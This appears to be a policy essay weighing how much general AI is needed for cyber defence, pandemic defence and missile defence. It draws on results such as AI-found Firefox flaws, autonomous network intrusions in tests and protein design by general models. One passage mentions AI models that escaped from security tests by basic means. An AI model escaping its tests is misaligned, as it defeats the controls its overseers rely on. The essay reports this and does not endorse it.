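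The best evidence comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had to fix the flaws the model found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how engineers built a system that lets a model propose a flaw, then write and run a test for it. Earlier attempts, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, had produced too many false alarms to be useful. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed a total of 423 security flaws that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

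The model made a large difference by itself. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, though it was also improving its methods. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old, and years of fuzzing had missed them. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

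Nobody knows how many attacks these fixes prevented. Mozilla doesn't usually check whether an attacker could use a flaw, and a single serious one is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection. Mozilla's logs also show that the model tried many times to get through one of those layers by a route that human researchers had used before. Every attempt failed because engineers had since redesigned that part of the browser, and they had done so before the model existed.

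The project also depended heavily on people. More than 100 contributed code, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Many organisations that run important software have far fewer engineers.

### What attackers can do with the same models

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately leave a way in. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testers switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

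A real company would be harder to break into than Zero Energy, which had no security staff watching for intruders and where a setup error gave the models a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that this closely related model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Strong security therefore still offers some protection to organisations that can afford it, but most can't, and a $50 attack is worth trying against almost anyone.

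Real-world attacks have so far been much less sophisticated. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency found that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

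To defend against attacks of that kind, organisations need to install updates, protect their accounts and disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online. They don't need general AI, or even a very good model. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The case for a more capable model depends on another kind of attacker, probably a state, that uses flaws nobody else has found. The November attacks are weak evidence of how common such attackers are, because the most skilled ones try hardest to avoid notice.

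### Weaknesses in cryptography

A very capable model might also find a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A hostile government that found such a weakness first could keep it secret and read other people's messages until someone else discovered it.

Updating a single program wouldn't remove this kind of weakness, because the flaw would be in mathematics that many programs share. But replacements for much of the older cryptography already exist. The newer American post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics, and some companies and governments have begun to switch to them.

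If the weakness lay in the older cryptography, the defence would be the new standards that people have already developed. Governments and companies can adopt them before anyone finds a weakness, but replacing the cryptography in banks, phones, factories and government offices is slow. The switch also can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

Being first would still be useful. If an American laboratory found the weakness several months before a Chinese one and reported it, the American government would have those months to speed up the switch.

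### Whether a specialist model would be enough

Narrow systems can find flaws and deliver fixes, since fuzzers find many flaws cheaply and update systems don't need to understand the fixes they deliver. Confirming a flaw or writing a fix is harder to leave to a narrow system because it requires knowing what the program is supposed to do, as the image library with the wrong colours illustrates. The Firefox flaws lay in code for web tables, colour pickers, internet address lookups and many other things.

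A developer could try to train a cyber specialist, a model that understands software very well and little else, but nothing in the record of the leading systems suggests that this would be easy. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning, not to special training in security. Its later restricted model, Mythos 5.1, isn't a specialist either. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic describes it as the same model as the publicly available Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for approved defenders and researchers. Zhang and colleagues report that two teams in DARPA's challenge adapted open models to the task, and only one used its adapted model in the final.

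Convenience partly explains this. The contestants had free credit for commercial models, while training their own was expensive and might not have worked. A company that sells one model for every purpose also has little reason to build a separate one for security. So a specialist model may well be possible. It could do without biology, persuasion and military planning, but it would need such broad knowledge of programming, networks and the uses of software that it would hardly count as narrow in the old sense.

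Leaving those out would make the model less useful to someone building a biological weapon, but not to someone planning a cyberattack. It might not make the model much easier to control either. Martin notes that the models that escaped from security tests in 2026 mostly used basic means, and a model specialised in cyber would have the skills to do the same. It would therefore be one of the less reassuring kinds of tool AI for Tegmark's purposes.

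None of these results used general AI in the strict sense. It could help defenders later, perhaps by rewriting old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of flaw. But Anthropic already lists such rewriting among the uses of models like Mythos Preview, so defenders can start this work without waiting for general AI.

### The head start

Whoever finds a software flaw first can decide whether to fix it or exploit it, so whether democracies must have the capability first is a harder question here than with a missile interceptor. Anthropic uses this to argue for an American lead, and it restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

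The value of that head start depends on two lengths of time. One is how long attackers take to get a comparable model. The other is how long a fix takes to reach users after somebody finds the flaw. Only flaws that defenders find early enough for the fix to spread in time are safe, so:

useful search time = time until attackers catch up − time to fix and deploy

Other American companies caught up quickly. Weeks after the Mythos announcement, the AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also well above the previous trend in cyber tests, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *AI cybersecurity updates for MDASH, Mythos, and GPT-5.5* (2026). OpenAI has safeguards against misuse and a reason to enforce them, so the danger will be greater when anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months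 in general ability, and probably by longer in cyberattack skills, where Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the top American models. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. A reasonable range for the delay is therefore 4 to 12 months, though attackers who steal a model or buy resold access won't have to wait that long.

For the second length of time, Anthropic reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to fix on average. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. That makes about two months in all. In a slower case, the fix arrives only at the end of the 90 days that researchers usually allow, and users need another 45 days, which makes about four and a half months. The useful search time is then:

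| Attackers catch up after | Fix and deployment take 2 months | Fix and deployment take 4½ months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | None |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1½ months |
| 12 months | 10 months | 7½ months |

These figures are rough. Attackers won't find every remaining flaw on the day they get a good model, so defenders have somewhat longer than the table shows. But the 45 days include only the time researchers wait, not the time users take to install updates, and some equipment is never updated. The table is much more accurate for a self-updating browser than for a water company with twenty-year-old control systems.

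Two months is plenty of time to search, since Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws within weeks. Repairing them takes much longer. By 22 May, developers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 97 of 1,596 flaws of all severities had been fixed. Even if developers had fixed all 75 serious flaws in the six weeks after the launch, at that pace they would need more than six years to fix 3,900. Anthropic expected the pace to rise as the 90-day deadlines approached, and thought its count missed some unannounced fixes. But several of the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, had asked the company to slow down its reports because they could not keep up.

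Companies that repair their own code do much better. In three weeks, business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model less capable than Mythos Preview. The Linux kernel project, which has many paid contributors, fixed more than a thousand in one month that autumn, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The shortage is of people to check and install fixes at organisations that can't afford to hire them.

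A government can therefore lengthen the useful search time by trying to keep attackers from catching up or by helping defenders finish sooner, for example by paying maintainers or replacing equipment that can't be updated. Finishing repairs a month sooner is as useful as gaining an extra month of lead. Faster repairs also compromise safety less than a faster race does, and they remain useful even if the rival catches up.

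Supporters of staying ahead can reply that the search for flaws never ends, because each new model may find some that the last one missed. When Mozilla went from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, it found ten times as many flaws, and it doesn't think it has found them all. If a Chinese model were the first to make the next jump of that size, the Chinese government could exploit the flaws it found until American defenders caught up. This is a good reason for democracies not to fall behind, and it applies to every generation of models. It will weaken only if defenders start to run out of serious flaws to find, either because they have fixed most of the old ones or because they check new code before releasing it, as Mozilla plans to do.

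A lead also helps defence only if the leading country gives its model to defenders. Intelligence agencies have reasons to keep some flaws secret for their own operations, and a rival may find any of those flaws too. Governments can also block defenders' access by accident. In 2026 the American government used export controls to suspend all access to Mythos 5, including defenders' access. It later allowed Anthropic to restore access for some American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

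None of this requires the leader to move as fast as it can. Defenders are safer when they get each new model some months before attackers do, and they need those months mainly to fix the flaws it finds. If American companies released new models half as often and stayed the same number of months ahead, maintainers would have twice as long to fix one set of flaws before the next arrived. The same slowdown would use up the lead, though, if Chinese companies kept up their pace.

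## Defence against biological attack and pandemics

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was more hopeful about cyber defence than about defence against disease, partly because a software fix can reach millions of computers overnight, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered. He wrote that a disease spreads by itself, whereas governments have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. He concluded that expectations of defence "should be limited".

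The strongest claim for general AI in this field is that nothing else could produce a countermeasure fast enough to stop an engineered disease. Amodei does not go that far. He wants to use AI to develop better defences and thinks future technology could conceivably give defenders the advantage, but for now he relies mainly on prevention. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (2026), which tracks governments' progress on faster vaccines, tests and treatments, is more optimistic and expects AI to significantly shorten the development of all three, though it also warns that AI could help someone create new biological risks.

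### How AI raises the threat

Amodei argues that very few people have had both the skill and the wish to cause a biological disaster, because people with the training usually have careers and stable lives, while those with the wish usually lack the training. He worries that an AI model that could coach a beginner would remove this protection. RAND counted the spread of weapons knowledge among its five national-security problems for the same reason. By mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested that models might already give substantial help, so the company added a separate classifier that detects and blocks dangerous answers.

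The biosecurity group SecureBio tested an OpenAI model in 2026 with its biological content filters switched off, and reported the results in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model set new records on three of four knowledge tests and could do protein design work. Those skills are useful to vaccine researchers too, so a company can't remove them without making the model worse for defenders.

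Amodei thinks the best objection is that few violent people would want to use a disease, because it might infect them, is hard to aim, and would take months of patient work. He considers this weak protection, since a single determined group would be enough to carry out an attack.

If Amodei is right about the threat, more capable AI adds to the danger it is supposed to counter. Whether a new model helps on balance depends on how well its developer safeguards it and how soon the defences it makes possible are in place. Competition can weaken those safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and Amodei worries that rivals will leave theirs out to save money.

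### Stopping an outbreak before anyone needs a vaccine

Many laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens. Ordinary matching software does most of this, and a specialised model that predicts what a protein does could help with unfamiliar sequences. The larger gap is legal, because no federal rule required suppliers to screen orders when Amodei wrote in January 2026. Congress could pass such a rule without any advance in AI. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that included genetic material from a dangerous virus.

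If prevention fails, the next task is to detect the outbreak. Hospitals can sequence samples from patients with unexplained illnesses, and public health laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage, which also reveals infections in people who never see a doctor. Software then searches the results for known pathogens and for unfamiliar sequences that become more common from week to week. The best tools for this are sequencing machines and fairly narrow statistical programs. A general-purpose model could help by reading hospital reports in many languages and connecting an unusual cluster of cases in one city with another elsewhere.

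Early warning matters because infections multiply. If they double every week, a response that starts three weeks earlier faces an outbreak one eighth the size. But AI can't analyse samples that nobody has collected. CEPI, an international partnership that funds vaccine development, points out in *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) that many regions where new diseases are likely to emerge have little surveillance, and that a government may hesitate to raise the alarm for fear that others will close their borders. Its example of success is Botswana, where scientists with a working laboratory identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in four travellers and promptly reported it.

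Physical protection needs the least AI. Good masks and ventilation with suitable filters filter out viruses that nobody has identified yet. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air but barely penetrates skin. AI might help engineers find cheaper materials or plan a building's airflow, but the main work is manufacturing the equipment, showing that it is safe and installing it. Because these defences do not depend on the specific pathogen, an attacker with better AI would find them harder to design around than a vaccine.

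### Specialised and general models for design

AI has made its most visible progress in vaccines and antibodies. Antibodies are proteins that attach to a specific part of a target, such as the surface of a virus, and can be used as treatments. To design one, a researcher needs a shape that fits the target and a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape. A laboratory then makes the candidates and measures the hit rate, which is the share that bind to the target.

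Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reported a 16% hit rate for Chai-2, a specialised model, against 52 targets. The team made at most 20 designs per target and went from design to laboratory results in under two weeks. Earlier computational methods had hit rates below 0.1%, so researchers had to screen thousands or millions of candidates.

The average hit rate hides large differences between targets. Chai Discovery found hits for just under half of its targets. If every design had the average 16% chance of binding, a set of 20 would contain at least one hit about 97% of the time. *Unified all-atom molecule generation with neural fields* (2025) reports that when its specialised model redesigned part of an antibody, 45% of the designs bound to a rigid site on one target and 2% to a flexible site on another. A model with a good average may therefore still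 fail on the next pandemic virus.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported the first substantial laboratory test of a general-purpose model in this role. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where the new protein should attach. The model wrote code to design the shapes of small binding proteins. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then supplied the amino acid sequences, and other specialised models chose which candidates to test, according to 羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the candidates, and 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding. One target accounted for 18 of the hits and another for only one.

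凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, an older specialised model. The two teams shared only some targets, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a general model is already better. An unreleased OpenAI model did beat RFdiffusion, 43.7% to 27.8%, on a computer test of whether designs have the required structure, but GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same kind of test. OpenAI had earlier written in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value because better scores may not mean more useful proteins.

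GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from molecules that already worked. It rewrote the binding loops of existing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new versions bound their target. This could be useful for adapting an older treatment to a mutated virus, though the experiment did not test this.

The difference between 11% and 19% would hardly matter in an emergency. If the hit rates applied equally to every target, a laboratory that tested 20 designs would have a 90% chance of at least one hit at the lower rate and about 98.5% at the higher one. At the lower rate, testing another 20 would close most of that gap. Hard targets, for which either kind of model may produce no hits, are a bigger problem.

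General-purpose models may contribute more by running specialised tools than by replacing them. In *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (2026), an AI agent decided which parts of a target to spend more computing time on. Starting from a human expert's choices, it raised the predicted hit rate from about 5% to 9% with 58% of the computing budget. An agent without the expert's choices explored more sites but had a lower hit rate than the agent and expert together.

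AI agents also improve when they can learn from experiments. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed aptamers, short strands of genetic material that bind to a target, over three rounds and revised their approach after each laboratory test. The hit rate for one target rose from zero to 26% and then 42%. For a second target, it fell from 10% to 4% before reaching 34%. Existing prediction tools that did not use the experiments did worse. A country that wants better designs may therefore gain as much from faster laboratories as from a more capable model.

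### What binding shows about a medicine

Binding to a target is an early test, and a molecule that passes it may still stick to healthy tissue, fall apart at body temperature or attach to a part of the virus that makes no difference to infection. 羅 notes that OpenAI's designs still have to be shown to be specific, stable, biologically active, safe and effective. The five targets listed in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) were all human proteins, so the experiment did not test the model against a virus or a bacterium.

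Binding matters more in a diagnostic test, which mainly has to detect the pathogen and nothing else, than in a vaccine. A vaccine delivers a piece of the pathogen, or instructions for making that piece, and the body produces its own antibodies in response. Vaccine designers therefore have to predict how the immune system will react, which is harder than predicting whether two proteins will bind.

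### How much time instant design would save

CEPI's 100 Days Mission, which the G7 and G20 have endorsed, aims to have a vaccine ready for its first emergency use within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. For COVID-19, American government scientists designed a vaccine within 2 days of the virus's genetic sequence being published, and Moderna began the first human trial on day 66, according to CEPI's *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days*. But the first authorisation by a strict regulator, for Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine, came on day 326, when the world had already recorded 1.6 million deaths. On the 100-day schedule, a vaccine would have been ready in mid-April 2020 instead of December, according to the Science Museum Group's *How to beat the next pandemic in just 100 days*.

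Under the plan, developers spend about 30 days adapting and making the vaccine, 60 testing it and 10 getting approval. If scientists already have a prototype for a related virus, design takes as little as 2 of the first 30 days, so instant design would shorten the total from 100 days to 98. Developers spend the rest of the 30 days on laboratory tests and making the first batches. Even 30 days is tight, since CEPI elsewhere allows five to seven weeks for clinical batches.

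CEPI estimated in 2022 that developers could produce a vaccine in about 250 days by combining the best methods from the COVID-19 response. Cutting the other 150 days to reach the 100-day target would depend mostly on preparation and on changes in the evidence regulators require. Scientists would build libraries of prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, and trial sites would stand ready. Regulators would allow emergency use in high-risk groups based on immune responses, before a large trial had shown that the vaccine prevented disease. Bennett and Embry (2025), in *Preparing for the 100 days mission*, similarly want developers to take such libraries through early human trials before an outbreak, supported by standing factories and reliable finance. AI can help design the prototypes over years, rather than in the days after an outbreak begins.

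However, the two-day figure is a best case. Some viruses have no prototype vaccine, and decades of work have not produced an effective vaccine for HIV. For a pathogen like that, better design could save years. It could also shorten trials by producing a vaccine that works after a single dose, which would remove the three or four weeks between doses, much more than the two days that instant design would save.

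### Whether general AI could shorten the later stages

Supporters of general AI can reply that it would do much more than design. It could plan trials, write applications, run factories and learn enough about the immune system to predict whether a vaccine will work. The following table shows how much that might save, though the figures in the last column are invented, but generous.

| Step | 100-day plan | With instant design | With much faster later stages |
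|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 days | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory tests and first batches | 28 days | 28 days | 20 days |
| Human trials | 60 days | 60 days | 35 days |
| Review and approval | 10 days | 10 days | 2 days |
| Total | 100 days | 98 days | 57 days |

Saving 43 days could prevent a great many deaths, so the reply is a strong one. Most of the saving comes from the trials. The table allows 21 days for a full immune response, which normally takes 14 to 21 days, and 14 days for recruiting volunteers, vaccinating them and analysing the results. To go faster, researchers would need early signs in the blood that reliably predict protection. CEPI thought in 2022 that gaps in biological knowledge were a bigger obstacle to this than computing. General AI might fill those gaps, but researchers would still have to check its predictions against human data, preferably before the emergency.

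Trial size also limits which rare side effects researchers can detect. If none of *n* vaccinated volunteers has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Pfizer's trial had some 44,000 participants, about half of whom got the vaccine, so it could rule out only side effects more common than roughly 1 in 7,300. A more intelligent analyst might guess which side effects to look for, but can't observe them in people who were never vaccinated. Regulators can accept more uncertainty when a disease is very deadly, but they would still have to judge how much risk to accept, even with faster analysis.

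Manufacture takes time for physical reasons too. The traditional contamination test incubates samples for 14 days, although faster methods exist. CEPI expects factory capacity to limit how quickly people get vaccinated after the first approval. Portable mRNA vaccine units can each produce over 100,000 doses in a few weeks, so a country of 50 million people would need about 500 of them to make one dose for everybody in that time. General AI could help operate the units, but somebody has to build them beforehand. Amodei acknowledges in his definition of powerful AI that the response time of the physical world may limit it.

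Existing models can do some of the work required in the last column, such as drafting applications and checking trial data. The new biology is the part that might need general AI, and its timing is the hardest to predict.

### Who has to be first

The systems that would protect people in an outbreak don't have to be general. Masks, air filters and vaccines contain no AI, and their makers didn't need general AI to develop them. Scientists developed mRNA vaccines, for example, before today's general-purpose models existed. Specialised models now design antibodies, and general-purpose models can help to run the specialised ones. General AI would add most where scientists still don't know what a good vaccine would look like. Tegmark's tool AI would cover nearly all other needs, provided that regulators also treated specialised biology models as potentially dangerous.

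Being first matters much less here than in cyber defence. A country that develops a vaccine against a pandemic has good reasons to want other countries to use it, because infections abroad can spread back to it. If a Chinese laboratory developed one first, Americans could benefit from it, and vice versa. But neither population could count on getting doses quickly, since access to COVID-19 vaccines was highly unequal and CEPI expects national interests to prevail when supplies run short. A country therefore has good reason to have its own vaccine factories and trial sites, which it can build without leading in AI.

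A hostile state is a harder case. If a rival used general AI to develop a disease that existing medicines could not treat, democracies might need comparable AI to understand it and respond. But they would need defences in place before the attack, regardless of which side had the better model the year before. Masks, clean air and early detection would give them more time to respond, even to a new disease.

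A lead could also give defenders time to prepare before models with dangerous biological skills become available without safeguards. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. In that time Mozilla could fix hundreds of browser flaws, but no government could refit the ventilation in its schools and hospitals or build a national network of vaccine factories. Even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would be short for such work, so governments would have to begin it long before they knew who would build general AI first.

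## Missile defence and nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner believes that a country with a large enough lead in superintelligence could make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. If he is right, a democracy with that lead could impose its will on China or Russia, but might have to accept theirs if it fell behind. Falling behind could also be harder to reverse than in a field like vaccines, because a country that has lost its nuclear deterrent may never get the chance to catch up.

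To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to defeat its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The United States spreads its weapons among silos, submarines and bombers, so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. Britain relies entirely on submarines, while Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that can move and hide.

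In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on the end of mutual assured destruction, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked whether AI could undo this protection. They explained their reasoning at length on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. An attacker could escape retaliation by destroying all of the other side's weapons before launch, cutting the links leaders use to order a launch, or shooting down the missiles fired in response. They doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable, but they are much less confident of this if AI leaps ahead within weeks or months.

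### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them. But the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A narrow machine-learning system can combine sonar with readings from magnetic detectors, which respond to a steel hull, and with satellite radar images, which may show a faint wake, but a more intelligent system would face the same shortage of data. To watch the whole ocean, a country would need an enormous number of sensors and underwater drones, some in waters where its rival could sabotage them. The rival could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy recommends, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

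The attacker also has to find all the submarines at once. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% each, it rises to about 90%, which still leaves about a one in ten chance that at least one submarine survives, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Some historical evidence supports the opposing view. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence tracked submarines and mobile missiles much better during and after the Cold War than most scholars believe. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy accepts that the US Navy had an advantage for perhaps two decades, but says it was never good enough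 for a disarming strike. Still, the episode shows that a country can be slow to notice that its deterrent has become easier to find.

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. Satellites and aircraft already collect more data than human analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training an image-recognition system. The attacker doesn't need an exact location, because it can bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. Suppose a launcher drives at 50 kilometres an hour and a missile lands an hour after a satellite photographs it, with 40 minutes spent on analysis and 20 on the flight. The launcher could be anywhere within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. Instant analysis, which a narrow system could provide, would shrink that area ninefold, to about 870 square kilometres. But no software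 can shorten the flight by much, and if the launcher drives twice as fast, the area quadruples.

The defender has other cheap options, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers and moving real ones at night or under cloud. None requires AI as good as the attacker's. However, Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime, so an attacker that achieved complete surprise would not have to hunt for them. A country that feared such an attack could keep some of its launchers on the road all the time, though this would lead to more accidents.

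Edward Geist, a nuclear specialist at RAND, thinks AI may help the side that hides as much as the side that searches. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks described "fog of war machines", automated planners that would fill an enemy's sensors with convincing fakes. They might also add signs of fakery to genuine radio traffic, so that the enemy could no longer learn what real traffic looks like. Insight Turkey's review of Geist's later book on the subject lists false signals, radar deception and physical dummies among the methods. A RAND study he co-wrote in 2026 similarly concluded that better decoys may offset better sensors, according to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable*. This is a good reason to doubt that more data will make everything visible, but it is less reassuring for a country that would have to deceive a superintelligence with much weaker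 models.

### Disrupting command

A country can also lose its second strike if its leaders can't see an attack or order a response. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including infrared satellites that detect launches, ground radars, bunkers and aircraft that serve as flying headquarters. Narrow AI systems could help an enemy track the aircraft and the mobile command posts. They would be little use against the deepest bunkers, which lie about 700 metres underground and may survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knows exactly where they are.

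Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, and the hardest to assess. General-purpose models can already break into well-built simulated company networks without human help. But nuclear networks are among the best protected in the world, with several independent channels and some equipment that isn't digital. An attacker would probably need to stay inside them for a long time, at the risk of discovery. Rehearsing on the real network would look like starting a war, so the attacker would have to practise on a model of a system whose details are secret.

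Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. The letter may order the commander to fire. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. But a delay could help an attacker who needed another hour to find the last launchers, so Lalwani wants governments to search their nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit. They can start with the models that already search for flaws in browsers.

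### Golden Dome

The remaining protection against a second strike is to shoot the missiles down. A missile from Russia or China takes less than 30 minutes to reach the United States and travels through space at about 20 times the speed of sound. Narrow software predicts its path and steers the interceptor. AI could improve the predictions and might also help tell warheads from decoys, which are light dummies that fly alongside them in space. AI would need reliable data on the decoys to learn the difference, but rivals can hide their best decoys or make them behave differently in tests they know others are watching.

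Lamb and Grego (2026) write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades but has not yet shown that it can intercept even one long-range missile under the conditions they expect in a nuclear attack.

Golden Dome is the Trump administration's attempt to build a much better missile defence. In January 2025 Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile, including Russian and Chinese ones. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a narrower first aim, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon plans to connect existing defences by 2028 to stop a small surprise strike on American leaders or an attack by a country like North Korea. A second stage would add new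 technologies, such as directed-energy weapons, by 2035.

Congress has given Golden Dome nearly $25 billion so far, and the Pentagon has tested its command software several times, as DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports. The first large tests checked whether sensor data reached the weapons that needed it, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for space-based interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

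Nobody outside the Pentagon knows what the whole system will cost. Guetlein says it will cost $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein objected that the CBO had not consulted the programme office, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*, but a CBO official says the Pentagon refused the CBO's requests for briefings. The two estimates probably describe different systems. Tom Karako, a missile-defence expert quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said the CBO had to guess how many space-based interceptors the Pentagon wants, and of what type.

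Those interceptors account for about 60% of the CBO's total, mainly because of how satellites move. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the explanation. An interceptor in space would hit a missile during the three to five minutes when its engines are burning, before it can release warheads and decoys. To be close enough, the interceptor has to orbit only 300 to 500 kilometres up, where it can't stay above one spot. The CBO assumed that 20 interceptors must always be within reach of an enemy's launch sites, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. Because nearly all the interceptors are out of reach of those sites at any moment, the country would need 7,800 in orbit. Thin air at that height drags each one down after about five years, so the country would have to launch roughly 30,000 over two decades.

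Without the space-based interceptors, the system would cost $448 billion, Defense One (2026) reports, but it would no longer do what Trump's order asked. Guetlein has told Congress that the Pentagon won't produce the interceptors if it can't afford them. The CBO thinks Russia or China could overwhelm either version of the system with the missiles they already have.

### What better software would save

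A simplified example shows how much AI could change these numbers. Suppose a defender faces 400 warheads, about as many as four Russian submarines carry by Lamb and Grego's figures, and each interceptor hits or misses independently. If each interceptor's chance of a hit is *p* and the defender fires *n* at each warhead, an average of 400 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ warheads get through.

| Chance of a hit | Interceptors per warhead | Total interceptors | Average number of warheads that get through |
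|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 800 | 36 |
| 70% | 5 | 2,000 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 2 | 800 | 4 |
| 90% | 3 | 1,200 | 0.4 |

The defender needs 2,000 interceptors with a 70% hit rate, or 1,200 with a 90% hit rate, to bring the average number of warheads that get through below one. Better guidance therefore saves 800 interceptors, but the defender still has to build 1,200. The CBO put the cost of building and equipping a field of 60 ground-based interceptors at about $15 billion, according to ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*. At that price, better guidance reduces the bill from $500 billion to $300 billion. Even with an average below one, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is about 62% with the 2,000 interceptors and 33% with the 1,200.

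Decoys greatly increase the number of interceptors needed. If each warhead travels with four decoys that the defender can't recognise, there are 2,000 objects to shoot at, and the defender needs 10,000 interceptors at a 70% hit rate or 6,000 at 90%. Software that recognised every decoy would cut these numbers back to 2,000 and 1,200, so AI could save more interceptors by sorting targets than by improving steering. But the software would have to be almost perfect. If it mistook 1% of the warheads for decoys, four warheads would get through however many interceptors the defender had.

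In practice, interceptor failures are also correlated. A fault or trick that makes one interceptor miss will probably make the next one miss too, so each extra shot adds less protection than the formula implies.

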